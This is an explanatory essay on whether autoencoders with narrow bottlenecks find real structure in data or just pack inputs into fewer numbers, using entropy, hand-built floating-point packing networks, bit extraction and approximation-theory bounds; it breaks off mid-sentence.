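# Whether an autoencoder's latent code captures a relationship in the data or only packs the inputs into fewer numbers

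## Fewer numbers and fewer bits

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. It takes in a set of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes them through a restricted middle layer, and outputs an approximation of the same numbers. The part before the middle layer is the encoder, and the part after it is the decoder. The middle layer's values for a given input are that input's latent code, and each value is a latent. Autoencoders date from the 1980s. Researchers have used them mainly to reduce the number of variables in a dataset and extract features for other programs, but also to remove noise and flag anomalies.

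Training reduces the difference between the network's input and output, called the reconstruction error. A loss function measures this error on a set of examples, often by summing the squared differences over all the numbers. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the multipliers on its connections) and biases (constants added at each neuron) in small steps that lower the error. The data needs no labels because the input is also the correct output. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, and the network can encode new inputs.

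A network that copied every possible input perfectly would be of little use, so designers make copying harder, commonly with a middle layer that has fewer neurons than the input has numbers. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) call this design undercomplete in *Autoencoders*, a chapter of their deep learning textbook, and write that it forces the network to capture the most salient features of the training data. People usually interpret a low reconstruction error as a sign that it has done so. If thirty numbers are enough to rebuild a picture of several hundred pixels, the network has presumably found some structure that the pictures share.

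An autoencoder can reduce the number of variables without reducing the number of bits. *A Synthetic Pseudo-Autoencoder Invites Examination of Tacit Assumptions in Neural Network Design* (Marron, 2025) describes a network built by hand, without training, that joins several unrelated integers into one long number and then separates them again. Its middle layer is a single neuron, but the value in that neuron has no fewer bits than the inputs had. Marron proposed examining whether trained autoencoders find a useful relationship in the data that makes compression possible or "mechanically pack the original data into fewer computer variables". Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish the two, because both kinds of network can bring it to zero. The bottleneck width counts latents, not bits, so a count of the bits in the code is also needed.

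### Entropy and total correlation

Information theory supplies the count. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to state its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each value and the sum runs over all of them. For sixteen equally likely values this comes to log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The joint entropy H(X, Y) is the same formula applied to pairs of values. It can never exceed H(X) + H(Y), and it equals that sum only when the two variables are independent. The shortfall is the total correlation, which for any number of variables is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

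TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Take a whole number x between 0 and 15, with all sixteen values equally likely, and let y always equal 2x + 5. Then y runs through the odd numbers from 5 to 35. Encoded separately, x and y take 4 bits each. But only sixteen pairs can occur, one for each x, so the pair also takes 4 bits. The total correlation is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 bits.

If y is instead drawn independently from the same sixteen odd numbers, each variable has the same distribution as before, with 4 bits of entropy, but 256 pairs are now possible and equally likely. The joint entropy is therefore 8 bits, and the total correlation is 0.

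Both kinds of pair fit into one number, so counting latents doesn't distinguish their codes. For pairs on the line, x is enough because it determines y. Independent pairs can be coded as 100x + y, which turns (3, 27) into 327, with y as the last two digits. The first code takes only 16 different values, so it needs 4 bits, whereas storing x and y separately would need 8. The code 100x + y takes 256 different values and still needs 8 bits, so it only packs the pair, meaning that it uses fewer numbers but no fewer bits.

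Marron also gives a complete set of weights for the line, in a network with two input neurons, one middle neuron and two output neurons. Every activation function is the identity, meaning that each neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged. The whole computation is

c = 1·x + 0·y + 0
x′ = 1·c + 0
y′ = 2·c + 5

where c is the latent code and x′ and y′ are the outputs. The point (3, 11) gives c = 3 and comes back as (3, 11). The encoder throws y away altogether. Whatever the network contains about the line is in the decoder, in the weight 2 and the bias 5. The point (3, 27), which is off the line, also gives c = 3 and also comes back as (3, 11). Fed the 256 independent pairs, the network would rebuild the sixteen that happen to lie on the line and get y wrong in the other 240.

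The latent code for a line is not unique. In a follow-up, *Meta-autoencoders*, Marron, Szekely and colleagues (2025) point out that the code for a line y = ax can be x or equally well 2x, provided the decoder halves it. They trained 1,600 networks with two inputs, one latent value and two outputs, ten for each of 160 lines through the origin. The slope a corresponds to the ratio of the two decoder weights, which is the same whatever the code's scale. An observer may therefore learn rather little from the latent value alone, because the relationship is in how the decoder links its outputs.

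Their other example is a circle around the origin, where a single angle is enough to encode any point. Here neither coordinate determines the other, because a given x usually leaves two possible values of y, one above the axis and one below. The dependence is still strong enough for one number to do the work of two without extra digits. (In the networks that they trained on circles, the researchers built the cosine and sine functions into the decoder by hand, so part of the relationship came from the designers.)

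Marron and colleagues call a class of points encodable within a tolerance ε if one function can encode each point as a single real number and another can decode that number to a point within ε of the original. The definition does not limit how many digits the number can have, so pairs of independent values satisfy it just as points on a line do.

### Why no code shortens every input

A counting argument shows that no encoder can save bits on independent pairs if the code is lossless, meaning that the decoder recovers every input exactly. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one. A code that shortened every n-bit string would therefore have to give two of them the same codeword, and the decoder could not recover both.

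Large savings are even rarer. Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any one code can shorten at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all n-bit sequences by more than k bits. For a saving of more than 20 bits, that is less than one sequence in a million. This assumes that the code is fixed before anyone sees the data, since afterwards it is always possible to write a code that represents the data as "1".

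In the worked example, a 4-bit code has sixteen codewords, so it can reconstruct at most sixteen of the 256 pairs exactly. The hand-set network succeeds on the line because the other 240 pairs never occur. The number of bits it saves depends on the data distribution, meaning which inputs occur and how often. An autoencoder that tolerates some error can drop bits on any data by rounding, so a comparison of bits is fair only at the same level of error.

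Real data seem to be highly compressible. Wolpert's 1996 no free lunch theorem states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible dataset. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that most of those datasets are incompressible, so the average is mainly over data from which nothing could be learned. The paper rejects the hypothesis that real datasets are as complex as randomly drawn ones, using ordinary compressed file sizes plus the size of the decompression program. This makes it plausible that an autoencoder trained on real data has found a relationship in the data, but it does not show that a particular autoencoder has, or what the relationship is.

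### Four reasons a narrow code can succeed

A saving in bits is not yet proof of a relationship between inputs. Rosas, Ntranos and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing*, split the total possible saving into two parts. Suppose the variable Xⱼ has room for Ωⱼ different values. Plain storage of all the variables then takes Σ log₂ Ωⱼ bits, and the most that a lossless code can save on average is

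Σ [log₂ Ωⱼ − H(Xⱼ)] + TC

The bracket measures how unevenly each variable uses its own range. The other term is the total correlation.

Suppose a computer stores x in a 4-bit field and y, which goes up to 35, in a 6-bit field. For the pair on the line, plain storage takes 10 bits and the joint entropy is 4 bits, so 6 bits can be saved. Two of them come from y alone, which takes only 16 of the 64 values its field allows, and the other four come from the relationship between x and y. For the independent pair, an autoencoder could still save the first two bits without finding any relationship.

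**A relationship between inputs.** The usual reading of autoencoders assumes this case, and the total correlation measures how many bits the relationship saves compared with encoding each input separately. The relationship can be loose. Grünwald's example is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. A short description gives the coefficients of Newton's law, the heights, and the small deviations of the times from what the law predicts. Some relationships can't be found by looking at two variables at a time. Rosas and colleagues take two independent fair coins and a third variable that records whether the coins differ. Every pair of variables is independent, but any two determine the third. The joint entropy is therefore 2 bits, while the individual entropies add up to 3 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

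**Uneven or sparse values within single inputs.** One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. It compresses to about 7,200 bits by the entropy formula, although no bit helps to predict any other. A sequence of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly does not compress. Sparse data are an extreme case of unevenness. If each of a thousand independent inputs is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, their joint entropy is about 81 bits, and a list of the ten or so active positions is already much shorter than the input. Reconstruction error is especially misleading for such data, because a decoder that always outputs zeros gets 99 per cent of the values right.

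The code 100x + y stores two numbers as one but uses no fewer bits. Packing and prediction can mix in large language models, which are networks that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one adjustable vector, a list of numbers, in front of a text. They left the language model unchanged and tuned only the vector, separately for each text, until the model could reproduce the text from it with at least 99 per cent of tokens correct.

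With the model Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could encode 1,568 tokens of text from books but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The difference was much smaller in bits. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about 4,866 bits for the books and 4,541 for the random words, a gap well within the spread between texts. The book passages could be longer because the model already predicts much of ordinary English without help, whereas for random words the vector has to supply almost all the information. The number of tokens per vector therefore depends on both what the vector holds and what the model's weights supply. The size of the vector doesn't show how much it holds either. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the vector consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in all, but Kuratov and colleagues measured less than a tenth of that amount of information in it.

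An autoencoder that memorises its training examples stores them in its weights, so the latent code only has to identify which example to reproduce. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe the limiting case, in which the encoder gives the i-th training example the code i, using a single latent, and the decoder looks the example up. Such a code needs 11 bits to identify one of 2,000 images, however many pixels the images have. They wrote in 2016 that this specific scenario does not occur in practice.

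Later experiments have found something related. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) reports on networks with far more weights than they need to fit their training data. When the experimenters repeatedly fed the output back in as input, most runs ended at a training example, and some networks turned arbitrary images into a training example in a single pass. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019), one autoencoder stored 2,000 training examples in this way. These results show that ordinary training can store the examples in the weights, which is the part of the textbook's scenario that looked far-fetched, although neither result is quite the textbook's index code.

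Memorisation appears to save many bits only if the decoder is left out of the total. The minimum description length principle, the subject of Grünwald's tutorial, includes it. In the simplest version, the description length of a dataset D under a hypothesis H is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data with its help. For the line, L(H) covers the slope 2 and the intercept 5, so a thousand pairs take 4,000 bits plus that small fixed amount, compared with 8,000 for storing x and y separately. For a network that has memorised its examples, L(H) includes the examples themselves and grows with each one added.

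## How a network packs several numbers into one

The neurons in Marron's packing network compute only weighted sums and biases. They can join two integers x and y into the code 100x + y, which is a weighted sum. Separating the integers again requires splitting the code between two of its digits, which no combination of weighted sums can do in exact arithmetic.

The network separates the packed numbers by exploiting the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their scale. Suppose the pair (3, 27) is packed into the code 327, and a calculator keeps four significant digits and drops the rest. Adding 100,000 to the code gives 100,327, which the calculator stores as 100,300. Subtracting 100,000 then leaves 300, so the last two digits of the code are lost. Subtracting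 300 from 327 recovers 27, and dividing 300 by 100 recovers 3.

### The network layer by layer

Marron does the same in binary, giving each input a field of m bits. The worked example puts three inputs, 3, 2 and 3, in fields of three bits each. The arithmetic keeps ten significant bits.

The first layer holds the inputs. The second is the bottleneck, a single neuron that multiplies the k-th input by 2^((k−1)m) and adds up the results:

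c = 3·1 + 2·8 + 3·64 = 211

In binary, 211 is 011 010 011, which is the three inputs written from right to left.

The third layer has three neurons again. Each receives a copy of 211 and adds a different large constant (512, 4,096 or 32,768). The hardware keeps only the first ten binary digits of the sum. A sum just above 4,096 has thirteen digits, so the last three become zeros. A sum just above 32,768 has sixteen, so the last six become zeros. The fourth layer subtracts the same constants, leaving 211 with none, one or two of its fields erased. In the fifth layer, each neuron subtracts the value in the row below it to isolate one field. The sixth layer then divides by 1, 8 or 64 to move that field back to its original position.

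| Row | Constant | Sum | Sum as stored | Constant subtracted | Next row subtracted | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 723 | 723 | 211 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4,307 | 4,304 | 208 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 32,979 | 32,960 | 192 | 192 | 3 |

The network would fail with exact arithmetic. Adding 4,096 and subtracting it again would change nothing, so all three rows would still hold 211 after the fourth layer, and the outputs would be 0, 0 and about 3.3. The activation functions are linear, so the network's only nonlinearity comes from the digits lost to rounding. Without it, a decoder with one latent could only produce points along a single straight line.

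OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes another use of computer arithmetic. Its networks had no activation functions and classified handwritten digits using a different quirk, that 32-bit floats smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ become zero. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight affects the error, uses the layers' formulas, which don't include this effect. A network trained this way reached 92 per cent accuracy on test images. Evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and follow the ones that help, reached 96.7 per cent with the same network by exploiting the effect.

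### How much fits into one float

The table applies to hardware that drops surplus bits, but most processors round to the nearest number they can store. Marron therefore requires every field to begin with a zero bit, so a three-bit field holds only the values 0 to 3. The erased part is then less than half of the smallest remaining step, so rounding gives the same result as truncation. In row 3, for example, the two erased fields total at most 3 + 3·8 = 27, which is less than half the step size of 64.

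Without the leading zero, the network can give wrong outputs. For the inputs 3, 5 and 3, where 5 is 101 in binary, the code is 3 + 40 + 192 = 235. Row 3 computes 32,768 + 235 = 33,003, and the nearest multiple of 64 is 33,024, so 256 remains instead of 192. The outputs are 3, −3 and 4.

A 32-bit float has 24 significant bits (23 stored bits and an implicit leading 1), which limits the number of fields. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, but only some above that. Row 1 adds 2²³ to the code, and the result must be exact, so the sum has to stay below 2²⁴ and the code below 2²³. The code for n inputs has nm bits, the first of which is always zero, so it is below 2^(nm−1). The condition is therefore nm ≤ 24.

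Twenty-four bits can hold eight fields of three bits or three fields of eight bits. Since one bit of each field is always zero, the eight small fields carry 16 bits of information in total and the three larger ones carry 21. A 64-bit float, with 53 significant bits, has room for seventeen three-bit fields. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel would need 784 fields of 9 bits, so the middle neuron would need 7,056 bits of precision. For the sake of argument, Marron lets the middle neuron hold as many digits as the inputs require.

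### A stack in one neuron

Decades earlier, theorists stored long strings in single neurons to give a network with a fixed number of neurons unlimited memory. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that a recurrent network, which feeds its values back into itself at each step, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with an endless tape. About 1,000 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. The network stores the tape's contents in two stacks, which are lists that change only at the top, and encodes each stack as the value of one neuron.

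That value is a fraction between 0 and 1, written in base 4. A 0 in the stack becomes the digit 1, and a 1 becomes the digit 3. A stack that reads 1, 0, 1 from the top is thus 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, or about 0.86. The network's activation function σ leaves values between 0 and 1 alone and clips everything else to that range. For a stack value q and a symbol a, the operations are:

push: q → q/4 + a/2 + 1/4
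read the top: σ(4q − 2)
pop: q → 4q − 2a − 1

When q = 55/64, the top of the stack reads as 4q − 2 ≈ 1.44, which σ clips to 1. Popping that 1 leaves 7/16 = 1/4 + 3/16, which encodes 0, 1.

The top symbol is easy to read because the digits 0 and 2 never occur. In ordinary binary, 0.0111 and 0.1000 are close together although their first digits differ, and longer strings can be closer still. In Siegelmann and Sontag's code, a stack with 0 on top always has a value between 1/4 and 1/2, and one with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. A function with a moderate slope can therefore separate the two cases however long the stack is. The code uses two bits of precision for each bit stored. Marron's leading zeros also use precision to separate neighbouring values.

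The same authors used a simpler code a year earlier, in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991). There, a neuron stores a whole number s as a binary fraction with s ones after the point, so adding 1 to s means halving the fraction and adding a half. The paper cites Jordan Pollack's 1987 dissertation for an earlier way of encoding a stack.

All these codes need more digits as the memory grows. Bates (2026) built runnable versions of the 1992 design in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*. One uses base 40, whose fractions have no exact binary form, so the stored value starts with a small rounding error. Every pop multiplies that error by 40. Bates calculates that nine pops are reliable with 64-bit floats, enough to check whether the brackets match in a string of eight. A version in base 4 was stable on typical inputs even with 32-bit floats.

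In practice, a stack also takes up more than one neuron. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) uses three neurons for each stack: one for its contents, one for its top symbol and one that records whether it is empty. Researchers still use packing to make networks narrower. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reduces a network's width from five to four by storing a Turing machine's current state in the first digits of the number that holds half of its tape.

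### The N-bit encoder problem

The N-bit encoder problem, a benchmark from the 1980s, is closer to an ordinary autoencoder. The network has N inputs and N outputs. Exactly one input is 1 and the rest are 0, and the network has to reproduce this pattern after passing it through a smaller hidden layer.

If every hidden unit can only be 0 or 1, d units have 2ᵈ states, so telling N patterns apart takes at least log₂ N units, or three for eight patterns. *On the Compressive Power of Boolean Threshold Autoencoders* (2020) studies autoencoders made entirely of such units. Their bottleneck width is the number of bits the code can hold, so they cannot pack several numbers into one unit.

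Hidden units with continuous values remove the limit. Kruglyak's *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem with Just Two Hidden Units* (1990) showed that two are enough for any N. One way is to assign each of the N patterns its own angle on a circle and have the two hidden units hold the cosine and sine of that angle. If each output unit's weights are the cosine and sine of its own pattern's angle, its weighted sum is 1 for that pattern and smaller for all others, so a threshold in between separates them.

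In this arrangement the angle encodes the information, and the encoder and decoder weights each contain the full list of angles. With eight patterns, the correct pattern produces a sum of 1 and its neighbours produce 0.71, so a threshold of 0.85 easily separates them. With a thousand patterns, the neighbours produce 0.99998. The network has to resolve differences of about one part in 50,000, or nearly 16 bits of precision, to transmit a choice that contains only 10 bits of information. The gap between the correct sum and its neighbours' shrinks with the square of the number of patterns.

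Phatak and colleagues (1993), in *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N*, proved that two hidden units are also necessary when N is more than 2. In the same year, Stork and Allen (1993) published *How to solve the N-bit encoder problem with just one hidden unit*. For both results to hold, the proof of necessity has to concern standard units. With only one hidden value, a standard output unit switches on for all values above some point or for all values below it, so it can't pick out a value between two others. A solution with one hidden unit must therefore depart from the standard network somewhere. Liang and colleagues (1995) gave a more practical version, in which the input weights and output thresholds grow only polynomially with N.

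The encoder problem involves both a relationship in the data and packing. The inputs depend on each other because only one of them can be 1 at a time. The eight equally likely patterns therefore need 3 bits rather than 8. A network with three two-state hidden units uses that relationship without any packing. Reducing the hidden units to two or one puts the same 3 bits into fewer numbers without saving any more bits.

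### Bits hidden in the weights

A network can also store packed digits in its weights and read them out when the input requires them. Theorists developed this technique, called bit extraction, in the 1990s to find out how many different labellings a network can produce. Most of the later work concerns ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

To read the first binary digit of a number b between 0 and 1, the network has to test whether b is at least 1/2. Two ReLU units can do this with a steep ramp:

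ReLU(s(b − ½) + 1) − ReLU(s(b − ½))

This equals 1 when b is at least ½ and 0 when b is at most ½ − 1/s. If b has n binary digits, the largest value it can take below ½ is ½ − 2⁻ⁿ, so a slope of s = 2ⁿ is steep enough to read the first digit. Doubling b and subtracting the digit just read then brings the next digit to the front. Long strings therefore need very steep slopes as well as very precise numbers.

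*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) speeds up the reading of a number's digits by extracting several per step. The paper bounds the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a network can give every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels, with suitable weights for each pattern. Its construction stores the labels for m·n points in the digits of a few long numbers. For m = n = 100 and one digit per step, its formula gives 3,302 parameters, enough for any labelling of 10,000 points. The saving is only in the number of parameters, because a hundred of them need a hundred binary digits each.

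The ramp also fails to produce a digit for inputs between ½ − 1/s and ½, where its output lies between 0 and 1. *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) notes that no ReLU network can extract bits correctly on the whole interval from 0 to 1, because its output is continuous and the digits jump. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing which numbers occur. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) writes strings of 0s and 1s as fractions in base 3, never using the digit 2. Numbers that start with 0 are then at most 1/6 and numbers that start with 1 are at least 1/3, whatever digits follow. This encoding uses about 1.6 bits of precision per bit stored, compared with two for Siegelmann and Sontag's. The paper traces the idea to work on the computational power of neural networks.

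Bit extraction can turn two long numbers into a lookup table. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), one number u contains a list of keys and another number w contains the memorised answers in the same order. In decimal, u might be 124783 and w 305118962. Given the input 47, the network goes through u two digits at a time, finds 47 in second place, and outputs the second group of three digits in w, which is 118. The network is 12 neurons wide however long the table is, but a table of a thousand keys and answers with 20 bits each takes about 62,000 layers and 20,002 bits of precision.

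A network can also pack numbers temporarily, in the middle of a larger calculation. The narrow network in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) has no spare neuron for the digits it extracts from its first input, so it adds them as a whole number to the neuron that carries the second input. If the digits are 13 and the second input is 0.4, the neuron holds 13.4 until a later layer separates them.

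### Earlier packing in a bottleneck

Marron writes that packing integers is an old idea, but "we are not aware of its use" in networks that use a bottleneck layer to represent the inputs as a single string and then reconstruct them. Earlier examples exist, but they had a different purpose.

The closest is in Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*. They wanted to know how narrow a network can be if it must still be able to approximate any function of a given class. Earlier constructions had kept every input and every output in its own neuron at all layers, so they needed at least as many neurons per layer as there were inputs and outputs together. Park and colleagues got around this by packing. Their encoder cuts each input, a number between 0 and 1, down to its first K binary digits and strings the results together:

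code = q(x₁) + q(x₂)·2⁻ᴷ + q(x₃)·2⁻²ᴷ + …

where q(x) is x cut to K digits. With K = 3, the inputs 0.625 and 0.25 are 0.101 and 0.010 in binary, and the code is 0.101010. A middle part, which they call the memorizer, maps this number to another packed number that contains the desired outputs. A ReLU decoder then unpacks it.

If the desired output is the input itself, the memorizer is unnecessary. The encoder packs d inputs into one number of dK bits, and the decoder recovers each of them to within 2⁻ᴷ. Together they form a bottleneck network that, like Marron's five years later, represents its inputs as a single string and reconstructs them. Park and colleagues don't present it as an autoencoder, but their theorem covers it. *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022) uses the same scheme with units that round down to a whole number.

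Siegelmann and Sontag's result arguably covers the case as well. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) compares their proof to a modern encoder–decoder, because in the proof one network turns the input string into a single fraction and another computes from that fraction. A Turing machine can copy a string, so one of the networks Siegelmann and Sontag proved to exist packs its input into one neuron and later outputs it unchanged.

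Marron's contribution is therefore narrower than the remark suggests. Park and colleagues used step functions to cut the digits exactly, and the 2022 version used rounding units. Marron needs neither, because the floating-point hardware cuts the digits. He also asks what such a network means for the interpretation of autoencoders, a question outside the scope of the papers on width.

The 211 network reconstructs all 64 combinations of three numbers from 0 to 3 without error through a single latent, even if the three numbers are unrelated. Perfect reconstruction through a narrow layer, usually read as a sign of structure in the data, can therefore occur without any. But the weights in these networks were set by hand, and training would not necessarily find them.

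## What continuity and stability rule out

Marron's decoder relies on hardware that cuts off digits, so its output jumps when the code crosses certain values. The layers of an ordinary autoencoder compute continuous functions, in which a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Approximation theory, which studies how closely simple functions can match complicated ones, sets limits on what continuous encoders and decoders can do with a narrow code.

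These limits disappear if the encoder and decoder don't have to be continuous. A compact set of data is, roughly, one that finitely many balls of any chosen radius can cover. If the balls are numbered, the encoder can output the number of a ball that contains the input, and the decoder can output the centre of that ball. The code is then a single number, and the error is at most the radius, which can be arbitrarily small. Bensalah, Nouy and Soffo (2025), in *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks*, therefore give zero as the best possible error for unrestricted maps at every code width of one or more, and call such methods "unreasonable".

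DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, required both maps to be continuous. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*, repeats their reason: otherwise a space-filling curve could describe any set with one real number. The best error under their restriction is the manifold width:

δₙ(K) = inf sup ‖x − D(E(x))‖

Here K is the set of data, E is an encoder that turns each x in K into n numbers, and D is a decoder. The supremum (sup) is the worst error over all x in K. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that this worst error can reach or approach over all continuous E and D.

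Requiring only the decoder to be continuous would not rule out packing. Peano's curve of 1890 is continuous and passes through every point of a square, so it is a decoder that can produce the whole square from one number, but its encoder must be discontinuous.

### A floor under the worst-case error

Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Autoencoding Dynamics*, proved that a continuous autoencoder with fewer latents than the intrinsic dimension of the data always has a worst-case error above some fixed amount. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. One of their examples is a video of a pendulum. Each frame may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, but the pendulum's angle and velocity describe its state completely, so the intrinsic dimension is two.

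The proof is easiest to follow for two-dimensional data and one latent.

1. Draw a circle inside the data. Each point p on it has an opposite point p′. Let 2C be the shortest distance between any two opposite points.
2. Compare the codes of opposite points by computing g(p) = E(p) − E(p′). Moving p halfway round the circle swaps the two points, so g changes sign.
3. Because E is continuous, g cannot change sign without being zero somewhere on the way. There, p and p′ have the same code.
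4. The decoder receives only the code, so it gives the same output for both points. They are at least 2C apart, so the output is at least C away from one of them.

For ℓ latents, we replace the circle with a sphere whose surface has ℓ dimensions. This sphere fits inside the data because the data have more than ℓ dimensions. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which replaces steps 2 and 3, guarantees that any continuous map from the sphere to ℓ numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same numbers. For example, at any moment, some pair of opposite points on the Earth has the same temperature and air pressure.

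C depends only on the data and the number of latents, so adding layers or training for longer cannot reduce it. The proof also does not use the decoder's continuity. In a square with sides of length 1, the largest circle has a diameter of 1, so the worst-case error with one latent is at least 0.5. An encoder that outputs x and a decoder that outputs (x, 0.5) reach this bound, so the square's manifold width is 0.5.

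The same holds for many independent inputs. Siegel gives a new proof of a formula that covers cubes. If M inputs vary independently between 0 and 1, the manifold width, which is the lowest worst-case error a continuous code with n latents can achieve, is ½√(M − n). A network can reach this by transmitting n inputs unchanged and outputting 0.5 for the others. For 784 independent pixels, thirty latents reduce the worst-case error only from 14 to about 13.7.

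The code 100x + y is a continuous weighted sum that gives every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 its own value. The theorem doesn't rule this out because these pairs are isolated points, with an intrinsic dimension of zero. If x and y can take any value from 0 to 100, however, (4, 0) and (3, 100) both give 400, and every decoder is wrong by at least 50 on one of them. Any finite training set also consists of isolated points, so a continuous encoder with one latent can always give each training example its own code.

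A simpler argument covers exact reconstruction if the encoder E and decoder D are differentiable. *Trajectory Manifolds for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the chain rule to D(E(x)) = x. The derivatives of E and D together have to preserve every direction in which the data vary, and a layer of p numbers can preserve at most p independent directions. The paper notes that this does not by itself exclude useful approximate codes. The Borsuk–Ulam argument does limit approximate codes, but only their worst-case error.

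### A small average error

Training usually reduces the average error, which can be low even when the errors on a few inputs are large. The following derivation shows that a continuous autoencoder can make the average error arbitrarily small with only one latent, whatever the dimension of the data.

A designer can divide the data into small cells and give each cell its own code value. The encoder outputs that value everywhere in the cell except in thin gaps along the walls, where its output moves continuously from one cell's value to the next. The decoder maps each cell's code value to the cell's centre. For a value in between, it outputs a point on the straight line joining the centres for the code values on either side. The reconstruction error for an input inside a cell is then no larger than the cell. An input in a gap may be reconstructed as a point in a distant cell, but as long as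 the data do not concentrate on the walls, smaller cells and thinner gaps bring the average error as close to zero as desired.

For example, if the unit square is divided into 10,000 cells with sides of 0.01 and the gaps take up one millionth of the area, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.0043, compared with 0.29 for a network that transmits only x. The worst-case error is still at least 0.5, as the theorem requires, but a random test set of a few thousand points would probably miss the gaps. The gaps are only about five billionths wide, so the encoder must be extremely steep there.

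Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, mention a related shortcut, which splits the data into many pieces, uses an autoencoder for each, and joins them together. They use as many latents as the data have dimensions, whereas the construction above needs only one latent.

A simpler example uses a curve that sweeps the unit square in k horizontal rows. The curve runs along the middle of each row and connects neighboring rows at alternate ends. The encoder moves each point vertically to the middle of its row and outputs its new position as a fraction of the curve's length. The decoder converts this fraction back into a point on the curve.

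The decoder reconstructs the x coordinate exactly. The error in y is uniformly distributed between −1/(2k) and 1/(2k), so its root mean square is 1/(k√12). The curve is about k units long and the code runs from 0 to 1, so the decoder stretches distances by a factor of about k.

| Rows | Typical error | Decoder stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.0029 | 101 |

This encoder jumps at the border between two rows, but thin strips along the borders can make it continuous, as in the cell construction. At the end of the rows furthest from their join, the code has to move along the whole of one row and back along the next as the input crosses the strip, so the output there can be almost a full unit away from the input.

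The row code is similar to digit packing, but continuous. With 100 rows, the first two decimal digits of the code roughly give the row, and the remaining digits give the position within it. Like digit packing, it saves no bits. Two latents need about 6.6 bits each, or 13.3 in total, to locate a point to within a hundredth in both directions. A single latent needs the same 13.3 bits to locate a point to within a hundredth on a curve about a hundred units long. The row code also makes the output fragile, because noise in the code moves the output about a hundred times as far as it would with two latents.

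### Limiting the stretch

A map's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two points. If a decoder has one latent between 0 and 1, its outputs form a curve no longer than this constant. The points within a distance ε of a curve of length L cover an area of at most 2εL + πε². If L is 10 and ε is 0.01, that area is about 0.2, so at least about four fifths of inputs spread evenly over the unit square have a reconstruction error above 0.01.

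This limit holds for the average as well as the worst case, and for any encoder, continuous or not. It also shows that the row curve is close to the best possible. A curve has to be at least about 1/(2ε) long to come within ε of every point in the square. A curve with k rows comes within 1/(2k) of every point, and its length is about k, which is roughly the minimum for that distance.

*Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (Cohen, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) defines the stable manifold width δ*ₙ(K) by the same formula as the manifold width, but requires the Lipschitz constants of E and D to be at most a fixed number γ. Cohen and colleagues added this limit because real inputs contain noise and computers calculate codes inexactly, and neither kind of small error should grow much on the way to the output.

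The Lipschitz constants of both the encoder and the decoder need a limit because the scale of a code is arbitrary. If the encoder multiplies the code by 1,000 and the decoder divides it by 1,000, the encoder's constant rises a thousandfold and the decoder's falls by the same factor, but the reconstruction doesn't change. A small decoder constant therefore means little unless the range of the code or the encoder's constant is also known. In *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems*, a survey of methods for simplifying simulations, Hesthaven, Peherstorfer and Unger (2026) write that an encoder and decoder with a low error are not enough for meaningful computation, and that regularity conditions such as Lipschitz bounds exclude pathological cases.

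Stable widths are related to bits through entropy numbers. The entropy number εₙ(K) is the smallest radius at which 2ⁿ balls can cover K, or in other words the best worst-case error of a code with n bits. Unlike Shannon's entropy H, it ignores how often each input occurs. Cohen and colleagues proved a Carl-type inequality, named after an earlier result by Carl for linear methods:

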